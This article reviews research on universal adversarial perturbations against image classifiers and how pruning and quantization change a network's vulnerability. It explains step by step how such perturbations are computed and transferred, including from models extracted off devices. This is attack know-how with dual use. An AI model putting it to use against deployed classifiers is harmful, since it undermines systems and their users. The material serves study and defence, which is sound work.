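# How pruning and quantization change a neural network's vulnerability to universal adversarial perturbations

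## What are universal perturbations, pruning and quantization?

A universal adversarial perturbation, or UAP, is a single fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier misclassify most of the images an attacker adds it to. Pruning and quantization are two standard ways of compressing a neural network to run on phones, cameras and other devices with little memory and power. Pruning removes parts of the network, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. Both change the function that the network computes. They usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, but that accuracy gives little indication of how the compressed network will respond to a UAP.

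### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns a list of probabilities, F(x), one for each class. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs are called its activations.

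Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the network's output fits the true label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is near zero when the predicted probability of the true class is near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

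An attacker can use the same method to change the image while keeping the weights fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, and a step along it raises the loss. Once the loss is high enough, the network's answer is wrong. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered in this way, so slightly that a person sees little or no difference.

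Most work on UAPs measures the size of a perturbation v by its max norm, ‖v‖∞, which is the largest change v makes to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of this norm. With ε = 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image, but none by more than 10, about 4% of the range.

Changes of that size do damage because they add up across many pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a single linear unit, which computes the weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η to the image adds w·η to the sum. If the attacker gives each entry of η the size ε and the sign of the matching weight, every contribution is positive and the sum rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of a weight. For example,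 if m is 0.01, pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 10/255 (about 0.039), the sum rises by about 1.2 for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 59 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss:

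η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the true label. One step of this kind, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That budget is large and plainly visible. On a photograph, a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a much deeper network. These are input-specific attacks: the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image.

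### One pattern for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single v could serve for nearly all images. Their definition sets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ q

Here x is a random draw from the distribution of natural images and q is the share of images that the attacker wants to affect, say 80%. The attacker must choose a universal perturbation before seeing the images it has to work on, whereas an input-specific perturbation can depend on the image.

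A universal attack is therefore an input-specific attack under an extra constraint. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that a network which resists every input-specific perturbation within a budget also resists every universal one within that budget. The converse does not hold, so evidence about one kind of attack only partly applies to the other. The constraint also makes the attacker's task harder. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, studies of universal attacks typically use ε = 10, whereas input-specific attacks often do considerable damage at ε = 2.

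The definition counts any change of label as a success, and the fooling rate is the share of labels that change. Shafahi and colleagues objected that this measure credits the attacker even when the perturbation corrects a wrong answer, so they reported the accuracy that remains after the attack. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) also compare the network's answer with the true class in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, the main study of UAPs on compressed networks. The fooling rate is close to the error rate under attack only when the network is accurate on unperturbed inputs.

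In the original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 others. At ε = 10, the fooling rate on the unseen images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F across six networks. A pattern computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images, even though at least half of the 1,000 classes had no image among those 500.

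Random noise is much less effective than a UAP of the same size. On a network named CaffeNet, a random vector with a Euclidean length of 2,000 changed the network's label for 10% of images, while a UAP of that length did so for 85%. To explain the gap, the researchers found, for many images, the direction of the smallest change that alters the label. These directions lay largely in a subspace of few dimensions, which would help a single pattern work on many images. A random vector from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace changed the label for nearly 38% of new images. The researchers proposed this shared structure as part of the explanation, which is plausible, though 38% is still well below 85%. They also found that a UAP makes the network assign most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm that computes UAPs does not aim for this.

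Networks are still vulnerable to universal perturbations after nine more years of work. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, reached an average fooling rate of 95.93% over five networks at ε = 10, compared with 82.46% for the original method. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolved a perturbation with a genetic algorithm, without using gradients. It cut accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a newer kind of architecture. They limited the perturbation's visibility in a different way, so these drops are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

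According to Matachana and colleagues, UAPs are more practical for attackers than input-specific perturbations, especially against small devices. An attacker who uses input-specific perturbations against a camera's classifier has to compute a new one as the scene changes, which requires computing power on the spot. With a UAP, the attacker can compute the perturbation once, on any machine, and then add it to any image.

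### Two ways to compute the pattern

The iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds the pattern up image by image:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image x from the training set and add v. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that carries x + v across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer switches.
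4. Replace v with v + r, and project the result back into the budget. Under the max norm, projection simply cuts off whatever exceeds the limit: with ε = 10, an entry that has grown to 13 becomes 10.
5. After a pass over all the images, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached q, and otherwise begin another pass.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, an older input-specific attack that treats the network as linear near the image and steps towards the nearest boundary. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes DeepFool as gradually pushing a single image out of its class region.

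The method's weak point is that each step is computed for only one image. A change that pushes the hundredth image over its decision boundary may move the third one back across its own, and the projection may undo part of either change. Shafahi and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to converge and that the DeepFool step makes it slow. The result also depends on the order of the images. Five random orders gave five clearly different patterns for GoogLeNet, all of them effective, so a network has many UAPs.

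Shafahi and colleagues replaced this procedure with ordinary optimization. They look for the pattern that maximizes the training loss over all images together:

maximize Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

They write an average where Matachana and colleagues write a sum, which makes no difference to the best v. The computation resembles the training of a network, with the pattern in place of the weights:

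1. Start with v = 0.
2. Draw a mini-batch of images, for instance 128, and add v to each.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to v for every image in the batch, and average these gradients into one, g.
4. Replace v with v + α · sign(g), where α is a small step such as 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.
5. Clip every entry of v to the range from −ε to ε, and continue with the next batch, for several passes over the data.

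Suppose that at one pixel the gradients for four images are +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. Their average, +0.125, is positive, so the pattern rises by one unit at that pixel, which strengthens the attack on three of the images and weakens it on the other. Matachana and colleagues also clip each image to the legal range after adding the pattern, so a pixel at 250 can rise only to 255 even if the pattern adds 10.

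Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a pattern could score well by greatly increasing the loss on a few images without affecting the others. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at a value β. An image that has reached the cap no longer contributes to the gradient, so the next steps work on images that the network still classifies correctly. On the Inception-V3 network, a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack than no cap.

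The gradient method is much faster than the iterative method and produces stronger perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues gave both methods the same 5,000 ImageNet images and ten passes at ε = 10. The iterative method took 9,856 seconds and reduced InceptionV1's accuracy on unseen images from 69.7% to 40.7%, while the gradient method took 482 seconds and reduced it to 19.8%. VGG-16's accuracy fell to 36.0% under the iterative method and 22.5% under the gradient method. The gradient method's strength also depends on the type of step it uses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, plain gradient steps left a network with 42.56% accuracy, while steps that use only the sign of the gradient left the same network with 13.79% at the same budget. A researcher who had tried only the plain steps would have overestimated that network's accuracy under attack by a factor of about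 three, and anyone comparing a compressed network with its original could make the same mistake.

A targeted UAP aims at one class of the attacker's choice, so that, say, every image comes out as "ship". Matachana and colleagues obtain it by a small change to the objective: they replace every true label yᵢ with the target class and minimize the loss instead of maximizing it. The step in the fourth line then becomes v − α · sign(g). (Their paper prints a minus sign for the untargeted attack too. That contradicts its stated aim of maximizing the loss, and the plus sign is the right one.)

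### White-box and transfer attacks

Both methods need the network's weights to compute a gradient or locate a boundary. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to a network, computes the pattern on it and uses the pattern against that same network. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on one network, the source, and uses it against another, the target, whose weights may be unavailable.

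Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each pattern on the network used to compute it and on other networks. The table gives fooling rates at ε = 10 for three of their six networks, with the white-box results on the diagonal.

| Source of the pattern | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on GoogLeNet | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
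| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Every pattern is less effective on networks other than the one it was made for, but none stops working entirely. Transfer is also asymmetric, since a pattern made for VGG-19 fools GoogLeNet more often than one made for GoogLeNet fools VGG-19.

These networks have quite different designs. A compressed network is much more similar to its original, and Matachana and colleagues describe how an attacker might exploit that similarity. The attacker buys a device, extracts the compressed network from it, computes a UAP on that copy and uses the UAP to attack the full-precision network that the same company runs online. (Full precision means that weights and activations are ordinary 32-bit numbers.) An attacker with access to the full network can also compute a UAP on it and attack the compressed copies on devices.

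### Why small devices need compression

Neural networks need compression because they have so many parameters. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) lists 26 million for ResNet-50, 60 million for AlexNet and 138 million for VGG-16. VGG-16's parameters take up 552 megabytes at 32 bits each, 138 megabytes at 8 bits and about 35 megabytes at 2 bits.

Running the network on the device, rather than sending images to a server, saves energy and time and keeps the user's data on the device. But the device has to fetch every weight from its own memory, and *Training Deep Neural Networks with Joint Quantization and Pruning of Weights* (2021) points out that most of the energy goes to moving data rather than to arithmetic. Using fewer or shorter weights therefore saves battery as well as storage.

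### Pruning

Pruning methods differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically the smallest ones. The tables of weights keep their shape, and an ordinary processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), unstructured pruning needs special hardware or software to speed up a network.

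Structured pruning removes whole units, usually filters. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input to produce one map of activations. A layer with 128 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 64 input maps, has 73,728 weights. Removing 38 of the filters, roughly 30%, leaves 51,840 weights and also shrinks the next layer, which receives 38 fewer maps. The result is an ordinary, smaller network that runs faster on any processor. However, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) notes that at the same share of removed weights, structured pruning usually gives a less accurate network, because it removes whole blocks even when some of the weights in them are useful. Which patterns count as structured also depends on the hardware. Engineers used to class patterns that keep only N out of every M weights as unstructured, until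 the chip maker Nvidia released libraries that exploit them.

Engineers also choose when to prune. To prune after training, they train a large network, remove parts of it by some criterion, and then train it a little further (fine-tuning) to recover the lost accuracy. Methods that prune during training, such as soft filter pruning, alternate between the two so that the remaining weights adapt as pruning continues. Pruning before training is also possible, but *ONNXPruner* (2024) describes it as generally unstable. The timing could matter a good deal for a universal attack, because a network pruned after training starts with the original's weights, and therefore its weaknesses, while one that loses filters throughout training may end up with entirely different weights.

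### Quantization

Quantization leaves the layout of the network alone and restricts the values that its numbers can take. The bit width n is the number of bits per value, and n bits allow at most 2ⁿ levels: 256 levels with 8 bits, four with 2. The simplest scheme spaces the levels evenly. For a value r between 0 and 1, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*, round as follows:

r_out = round((2ⁿ − 1) · r) / (2ⁿ − 1)

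With n = 2, the multiplier is 3 and the possible outputs are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying 0.37 by 3 gives 1.11, which rounds to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 1/3. The same value becomes 6/15, or 0.4, with 4 bits and 94/255, or about 0.369, with 8 bits. The largest possible rounding error falls from 1/6 at 2 bits to about 0.002 at 8 bits.

Weights can be negative, so for bit widths above one, Zhou and colleagues scale them to between 0 and 1, round them, and then rescale the result to between −1 and 1. At 2 bits, every weight in a layer becomes −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. Quantizing the weights alone saves storage. Quantizing the activations as well lets the device replace floating-point multiplication with simpler integer operations, and the amount of computation is then proportional to the product of the two bit widths. Zhou and colleagues found that activations generally need more bits than weights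 to maintain accuracy. In most of their experiments, they left the weights of the first and last layers unquantized.

Quantization levels can be evenly spaced (uniform) or unevenly spaced (non-uniform). Non-uniform schemes can put levels closer together where most values lie, which preserves more information. However, *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) calls uniform quantization the de facto standard because it is simple and suits common hardware.

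As with pruning, the timing of quantization affects accuracy. Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished network, moving them away from the values reached in training. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding during training, so the weights can adjust to compensate for it. This often gives better accuracy but requires retraining. Quantization can barely affect accuracy on easy data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one of Zhou and colleagues' networks scored 97.6% with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, against 97.5% at full precision. The loss can be larger on photographs of varied objects. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, quantization barely changed accuracy on MNIST but lowered it noticeably on CIFAR-10.

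Rounding can erase a small adversarial change or enlarge it. At 2 bits, every activation between 1/6 and 1/2 becomes 1/3, so a perturbation that shifts one from 0.37 to 0.45 has no effect after rounding. But a shift from 0.48 to 0.52, only half as large, crosses the threshold at 1/2 and changes the rounded value from 1/3 to 2/3, a change more than eight times the size of the original shift. This arithmetic alone doesn't determine which effect is larger over a whole network. Rounding also makes robustness harder to measure. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so both training and attacks need a substitute derivative (the straight-through estimator). If the substitute gives an attack poor gradients, the attack can fail and make a network look robust when it is not, a problem called gradient masking.

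## How has the effect of compression on universal attacks been measured?

Most of the direct evidence comes from one set of experiments, which Matachana and colleagues published as a working paper in December 2020 and presented at an AAAI workshop in 2021. They trained one full-precision network and nine compressed ones, and attacked all ten with UAPs.

### The ten networks

All ten networks are versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Matachana and colleagues ran the whole comparison once on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN. Both datasets consist of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes.

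Post-training pruning (PP) removed the units of the full network that were least active on a separate validation set, then fine-tuned what was left. PP2, PP3 and PP4 each had a single block of layers pruned and are named after that block. The pruning rate was chosen so that the network would lose no more than 5% of its accuracy.

Soft filter pruning (SFP) prunes a network during training. After each epoch, or pass over the training images, it sets the filters with the smallest norms to zero, but these filters can become nonzero again in the next epoch. When training ends, SFP removes the filters that are zero. Two other networks combine SFP with a method that alters the training images. SFP+M uses mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and SFP+C uses cutout, which blanks out a square of 16 × 16 pixels, up to a quarter of the image.

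The quantized networks Q2, Q3 and Q4 use 2, 3 and 4 bits for the weights and activations of their hidden layers, and 8 bits for those of the first and last layers. The researchers quantized the networks during training with additive powers-of-two quantization, a non-uniform scheme in which every level is a sum of powers of two.

The table gives each network's accuracy on unperturbed images, known as clean accuracy.

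| Network | Compression | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 94.02% | 97.26% |
| SFP | soft filter pruning | 79.51% | 96.81% |
| SFP+M | the same, with mixup | 86.09% | 96.82% |
| SFP+C | the same, with cutout | 83.54% | 97.11% |
| PP2 | post-training pruning, block 2 | 91.65% | 93.67% |
| PP3 | post-training pruning, block 3 | 93.52% | 93.61% |
| PP4 | post-training pruning, block 4 | 94.09% | 94.14% |
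| Q2 | 2-bit quantization | 90.47% | 95.46% |
| Q3 | 3-bit quantization | 92.57% | 95.31% |
| Q4 | 4-bit quantization | 92.20% | 94.99% |

The researchers computed every UAP with the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues. In the white-box tests, they attacked each network with its own UAP at budgets from 2 to 12. In the transfer tests, they tried each UAP on the other networks at a budget of 10. They also used a budget of 10 for targeted attacks, with a separate UAP for each combination of network, dataset and target class, 200 in all.

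In the white-box tests, only the quantized networks on CIFAR-10 were clearly more robust than the full network, and the researchers suspected that this was due to gradient masking. At equal budgets, the attacks also did much more damage on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. Matachana and colleagues describe this as a correlation between high clean accuracy and low error under attack. The correlation seems to hold mainly between the two datasets, because on CIFAR-10 the quantized networks have lower clean accuracy than the full network but still make fewer errors under attack.

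### What the success rates count

The main measure in the study is the universal evasion rate (UER), the share of perturbed images that the network labels wrongly. For a pattern v and a set of test images X, it is

UER(v) = |{x ∈ X : f(x + v) ≠ C(x)}| / |X|

where C(x) is the true class of x and the vertical bars count the images in a set. For targeted attacks, the researchers use the targeted success rate (TSR), the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to the target class t:

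TSR(v, t) = |{x ∈ X : f(x + v) = t}| / |X|

Many papers on compressed networks report adversarial accuracy, the share of perturbed images that the network still labels correctly. Examples are *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) and *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of quantized networks on small devices. UER is 100% minus adversarial accuracy.

The fooling rate counts changed labels instead, so it can differ from UER. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), for instance, still uses it for UAPs. For example, a network might label 795 of 1,000 images correctly and 205 wrongly before the attack. The pattern might then turn 415 correct answers into errors, correct 20 errors, change 100 errors to another wrong class and leave the other 85 as they were. The network now labels 415 + 100 + 85 = 600 images wrongly,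 a UER of 60%, but 415 + 20 + 100 = 535 labels have changed, a fooling rate of 53.5%.

None of these measures has a baseline of zero. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), a random perturbation had a fooling rate of 8–10%. With ten equally common classes, an accurate network assigns about 10% of unperturbed images to any given class, so TSR starts near 10%. The full network's average TSR on CIFAR-10 was 55%. If all the images in the target class kept their label, the attack moved half of the other images into that class (45 of the 90 in every hundred). UER has a practical ceiling. A pattern that makes the network assign every image to one class gives a UER of 90%, because the images that belong to that class are still classified correctly.

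Input-specific attacks often reduce accuracy to zero, which makes it impossible to tell a slightly weak network from a very weak one. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reports a clean accuracy of 94.46% for a full-precision ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.02% reported by Matachana and colleagues. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps on each image. Universal attacks on the same kind of network leave more room for comparison.

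The measured effect also depends on the perturbation budget. In *David and Goliath*, the adversarial accuracy of full-precision and 16-bit networks fell smoothly as the perturbation grew, while that of 8-bit networks fell in steps, changing only when the perturbation passed a threshold. A test at one budget could therefore fall on either side of a step. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark of pruning methods designed for robustness, recommends curves over many budgets for a similar reason. Both works concern input-specific attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about UAPs. Matachana and colleagues give a curve for their untargeted white-box attacks, but their transfer and targeted results use a single budget of 10.

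### Errors that need no attack

UER includes the images that a network misclassifies without any perturbation. On CIFAR-10, SFP misclassifies 20.5% of clean images and the full network 6.0%, so SFP's UER starts 14.5 points higher than the full network's before any attack.

A simple correction is to ask what share of its correct answers a network loses. If e is the error rate on clean images, this share is

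loss = (UER − e) / (1 − e)

If both networks had a UER of 60% (an invented figure), the attack would have destroyed (60 − 6.0) / 94.0, or 57%, of the full network's correct answers and (60 − 20.5) / 79.5, or 50%, of SFP's. The raw rates would be equal even though the attack did more harm to the full network. If the attack instead destroyed exactly half of each network's correct answers, the full network's UER would be 53% and SFP's 60%. SFP would look more vulnerable only because it had a higher error rate on clean inputs.

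The correction is inexact because it subtracts the errors the attack fixes from the new ones it causes. In the example with 1,000 images, it gives a loss of 49.7%, but the pattern spoiled 415 of the 795 correct answers, or 52.2%. An exact figure requires the network's answer for each image before and after the attack.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) make an equivalent correction in part of *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They report accuracy under attack and also the ratio of that accuracy to clean accuracy, which is one minus the loss defined above. Matachana and colleagues report only the raw rates, so readers have to make the adjustment themselves from the accuracy table.

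The adjustment strengthens the original finding for the quantized networks. They mislabel 7.4% to 9.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, more than the full network does, so clean errors cannot explain their lower UER. On SVHN, the adjustment matters most for post-training pruning. PP2, PP3 and PP4 mislabel about 6% of clean images, compared with 2.7% for the full network, and this difference alone could account for a UER gap of up to 3.7 points.

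### How much did the researchers compress?

Matachana and colleagues report removing 10% of the filters in each layer for SFP and 30% of the activations in one block for PP. If every layer keeps 90% of its filters, a typical layer keeps about 81% of its weights, since it loses inputs as well as outputs. Quantizing to 4 bits makes the hidden layers' stored weights eight times smaller, and quantizing to 2 bits makes them sixteen times smaller. The study therefore compares mild pruning with severe quantization, and a difference between the two may reflect the amount of compression as much as the method. Later researchers have pruned more heavily, up to 50% of filters in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, but they tested input-specific attacks.

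Even these percentages are open to doubt. The paper defines the SFP pruning rate as the share of filters removed and sets it to 0.9, but then says this means removing 10%. In a layer with 512 filters, that is the difference between removing about 461 filters and removing about 51. The PP rate, defined as the share of units removed, has the same problem, because it is set to 0.7 but the text gives 30%.

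The explanation is probably right and the definition wrong. The official code for soft filter pruning (SFP) sets the rate to 0.7 in its ImageNet commands, but the SFP paper reports pruning 30% of the filters in those experiments, so the rate in the code is the share of filters kept. Matachana and colleagues cite the SFP paper for their setting and may have combined its definition with the code's convention.

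### Why did SFP lose so much accuracy?

A fall from 94.0% to 79.5% is far more than removing 10% of the filters should cause. He, Kang and colleagues (2018) introduced SFP in *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and found no loss of accuracy at this rate on CIFAR-10. ResNet-56 scored 93.89% with 10% of its filters pruned and 93.59% without pruning, and ResNet-110 scored 93.83% and 93.68%. With 40% pruned, ResNet-56 still reached 92.26%. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) reports an independent rerun using the inventors' code, where the largest loss at 10% was 0.41 points, for ResNet-20. He and colleagues tested ResNet-18 only on ImageNet, where pruning 30% of the filters lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points.

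Undertraining is a plausible cause. SFP sets filters to zero a last time when training ends, with no training afterward to recover, so a run that stops before the weak filters have become unimportant will lose accuracy. The paper is also unclear about how the network was trained. It gives an initial learning rate of 0.1 and, in the next sentence, a learning rate of 0.0001. The smaller number may be a slip for weight decay, a separate setting that keeps weights small. Too low a learning rate does reduce accuracy. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, an unpruned ResNet-50 reached 93.48% on CIFAR-10 with an initial rate of 0.1 and 91.06% with 0.01.

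Heavy pruning could also explain the 79.5%. If the researchers did remove 90% of the filters, a typical layer kept only about 1% of its weights. *Asymptotic Soft Filter Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a follow-up by SFP's inventors, confirms that plain SFP performs worse than their improved version when the pruning is heavy. SFP can also fail for unexplained reasons. When He and colleagues applied it to an already trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy dropped by 14.0 points, and they left the matter to future work.

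The other SFP results don't show why the SFP network's accuracy was low on CIFAR-10. Mixup raised its accuracy there by 6.6 points, which is odd for an undertrained or very small network, since mixup makes the training task harder. On SVHN, SFP came within half a point of the full network's accuracy, so the method worked there. The SFP network on CIFAR-10 is a poor test of pruning, because whatever lowered its accuracy could also explain its response to a UAP. The SVHN results are a fairer test of SFP.

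Matachana and colleagues did not train a full network with mixup or cutout, so the effects of SFP+M and SFP+C could come from the altered images, the pruning or both. They also did not include a second full network trained from a different random start, which would have shown how much two networks differ without any compression.

### Repeated runs and later studies

Matachana and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. In a study by He and colleagues, who trained each CIFAR-10 network three times, the standard deviations in accuracy at 10% pruning were between 0.09 and 0.33 points. The 0.07-point gap between PP4 and the full network on CIFAR-10 is therefore meaningless, but the 14.5-point fall for SFP is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs. There is no similar estimate of variation for UER. If Matachana and colleagues tested each pattern on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test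 images, the choice of images adds an uncertainty of only about one point either way. Retraining the network or recomputing the pattern could change the result by more, and the study gives no way to estimate how much, so small differences in UER between its networks deserve little weight.

No replication appears to have been published as of October 2026, although the researchers linked to code in their workshop slides. A review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, tabulates six papers on quantization and eight on pruning. None of the attacks in its tables is a universal perturbation, and the results for input-specific attacks conflict. Later work has also mostly tested input-specific attacks. For example, *Breaking TinyML* (2026) tests PGD and the fast gradient sign method on 8-bit hardware.

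The closest later evidence on UAPs comes from Barsbey and colleagues, who mostly compare networks that they have not yet compressed. They train some of these to be more compressible, for instance by concentrating the weights in a few strong units so that the rest would be easy to prune. In one experiment with fully connected networks, they increased compressibility while holding the overall size of the weights constant, and the networks became more vulnerable to universal perturbations. In a control experiment, they increased the size of the weights instead, which strengthened input-specific attacks but not universal ones. Together, the experiments separate the effect of compressibility from that of weight size, which Matachana and colleagues could not do. Neither experiment repeats Matachana and colleagues' comparison of a finished network with its pruned or quantized versions.

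## Does pruning protect against a perturbation made for the pruned network?

Pruning gives little protection when an attacker can compute a UAP on the pruned network itself. Matachana and colleagues found no pruned network that was clearly more robust to untargeted UAPs than the full network. Some pruned networks withstood targeted UAPs better, but the gains were clearest in networks trained on altered images, so pruning may not be the cause.

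### Two ways to choose what to remove

Post-training pruning removes the units that ordinary images activate least. It averages each hidden unit's activation over the validation images, ranks the units in each chosen layer by this average, and removes a fixed share of the lowest-ranked units before fine-tuning. In a layer of ten units, a rate of 30% removes the three least active, even if their weights are large. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) had used the same idea against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network during training. They could remove some backdoors by pruning only the last layer.

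Soft filter pruning (SFP) selects filters by their weights, not by their responses to images. It computes a norm of each filter's weights, such as the Euclidean norm, and zeroes the filters with the smallest norms in all layers at once. Training still updates the zeroed filters during the next epoch, so they can recover.

Suppose a layer has ten filters and SFP zeroes one after each epoch. Filter A has the smallest norm, 0.2, so SFP zeroes it. During the next epoch, A's norm grows back to 0.5, while filter B's is 0.4, so SFP now zeroes B instead. No choice is final until training ends, and all the other filters keep changing in the meantime.

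### Mixup and cutout

Two of the three SFP networks also had data augmentation, that is, altered training images. Mixup blends two images, xᵢ and xⱼ, and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose xᵢ shows a cat, xⱼ shows a ship, and λ is 0.7. Each pixel value in the mixed image is then 0.7 times the cat image's value plus 0.3 times the ship image's, and the correct answer is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "ship". The network learns to change its output gradually between one image and another. "mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" claims that this also makes a network less sensitive to adversarial examples.

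Cutout blanks a randomly chosen part of each image, which discourages the network from relying on any one visual feature. It suits some datasets better than others. A 16 × 16 square usually leaves part of a CIFAR-10 object visible, but it can cover the whole digit in an SVHN image. The network then trains on an image labeled with a digit that is no longer visible.

### Untargeted attacks

In white-box tests by Matachana and colleagues, none of the six pruned networks was noticeably more robust than the full network on either dataset. The universal evasion rate (UER) rose with the perturbation budget.

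On CIFAR-10, the SFP network makes many more errors on clean images than the full network, so raw error rates could hide a small gain in robustness. This is much less of a concern on SVHN, where all three SFP networks come within half a point of the full network's clean accuracy and also show no gain.

This result is unsurprising for a white-box attack. To protect the network, pruning would have to eliminate every effective pattern of the permitted size. Disabling the pattern that worked on the full network isn't enough, because the attacker maximizes the loss of the pruned network. Post-training pruning is especially unlikely to eliminate every such pattern because it keeps the most active units, which seem to be the ones a UAP exploits.

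### Targeted attacks

The targeted results are more varied. At a budget of 10, the full network's targeted success rate (TSR) on CIFAR-10 averaged 55%, and the easiest targets were deer, frog and truck. On SVHN, the TSR was between 55% and 67% for nine digits and 43% for the digit 1. The table shows how the pruned networks compared.

| Network | TSR on CIFAR-10, compared with the full network | TSR on SVHN, compared with the full network |
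|---|---|---|
| SFP | lower for 7 classes, higher for cat, dog and ship | slightly higher |
| SFP with mixup | lower for all 10 classes | much lower for the digits 3 and 8 |
| SFP with cutout | lower for all 10 classes | slightly higher |
| Post-training pruning | higher for some classes, notably bird, cat and ship | little different |

The result for SFP alone on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of protection. If pruning had no effect and each class were equally likely to go up or down, seven or more of the ten would go down about 17% of the time. All ten would go down about 0.1% of the time, so the results with mixup and cutout are harder to attribute to chance. But both percentages assume that the classes are independent. The classes share one trained network, so another training run could shift them all together.

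SFP's low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also complicates the comparison, because a network that often errs may assign more or less than a tenth of clean images to a given class, so its TSR need not start near 10%. If the SFP network labeled too many clean images "cat", for example, its TSR for that class would start above 10%. The published TSR values do not separate this bias from the effect of the UAP.

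A network can become harder to steer towards each class without making fewer errors overall. If a UAP causes a truck to be classified as a car, the error raises the UER, but the attack has failed if its target was "frog". An untargeted attack can also exploit whichever wrong classes are easiest to reach. The drop in TSR for SFP with mixup or cutout therefore matters much more to an attacker who wants a particular class than to one who only wants the classifier to be wrong.

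### Was it the pruning or the training images?

Matachana and colleagues did not test an unpruned network with mixup or cutout, so their results only partly separate the effect of the altered images from that of pruning. On CIFAR-10, the network with SFP and mixup is much more robust to targeted UAPs than the network with SFP alone, although both have the same pruning rate. Mixup therefore contributed something, at least in a pruned network. On SVHN, SFP alone made the network slightly worse, so pruning by itself cannot explain the large drop for the digits 3 and 8. Mixup might have had the same effect on an unpruned network, or it might work only in combination with SFP, so the gain isn't evidence that pruning protects.

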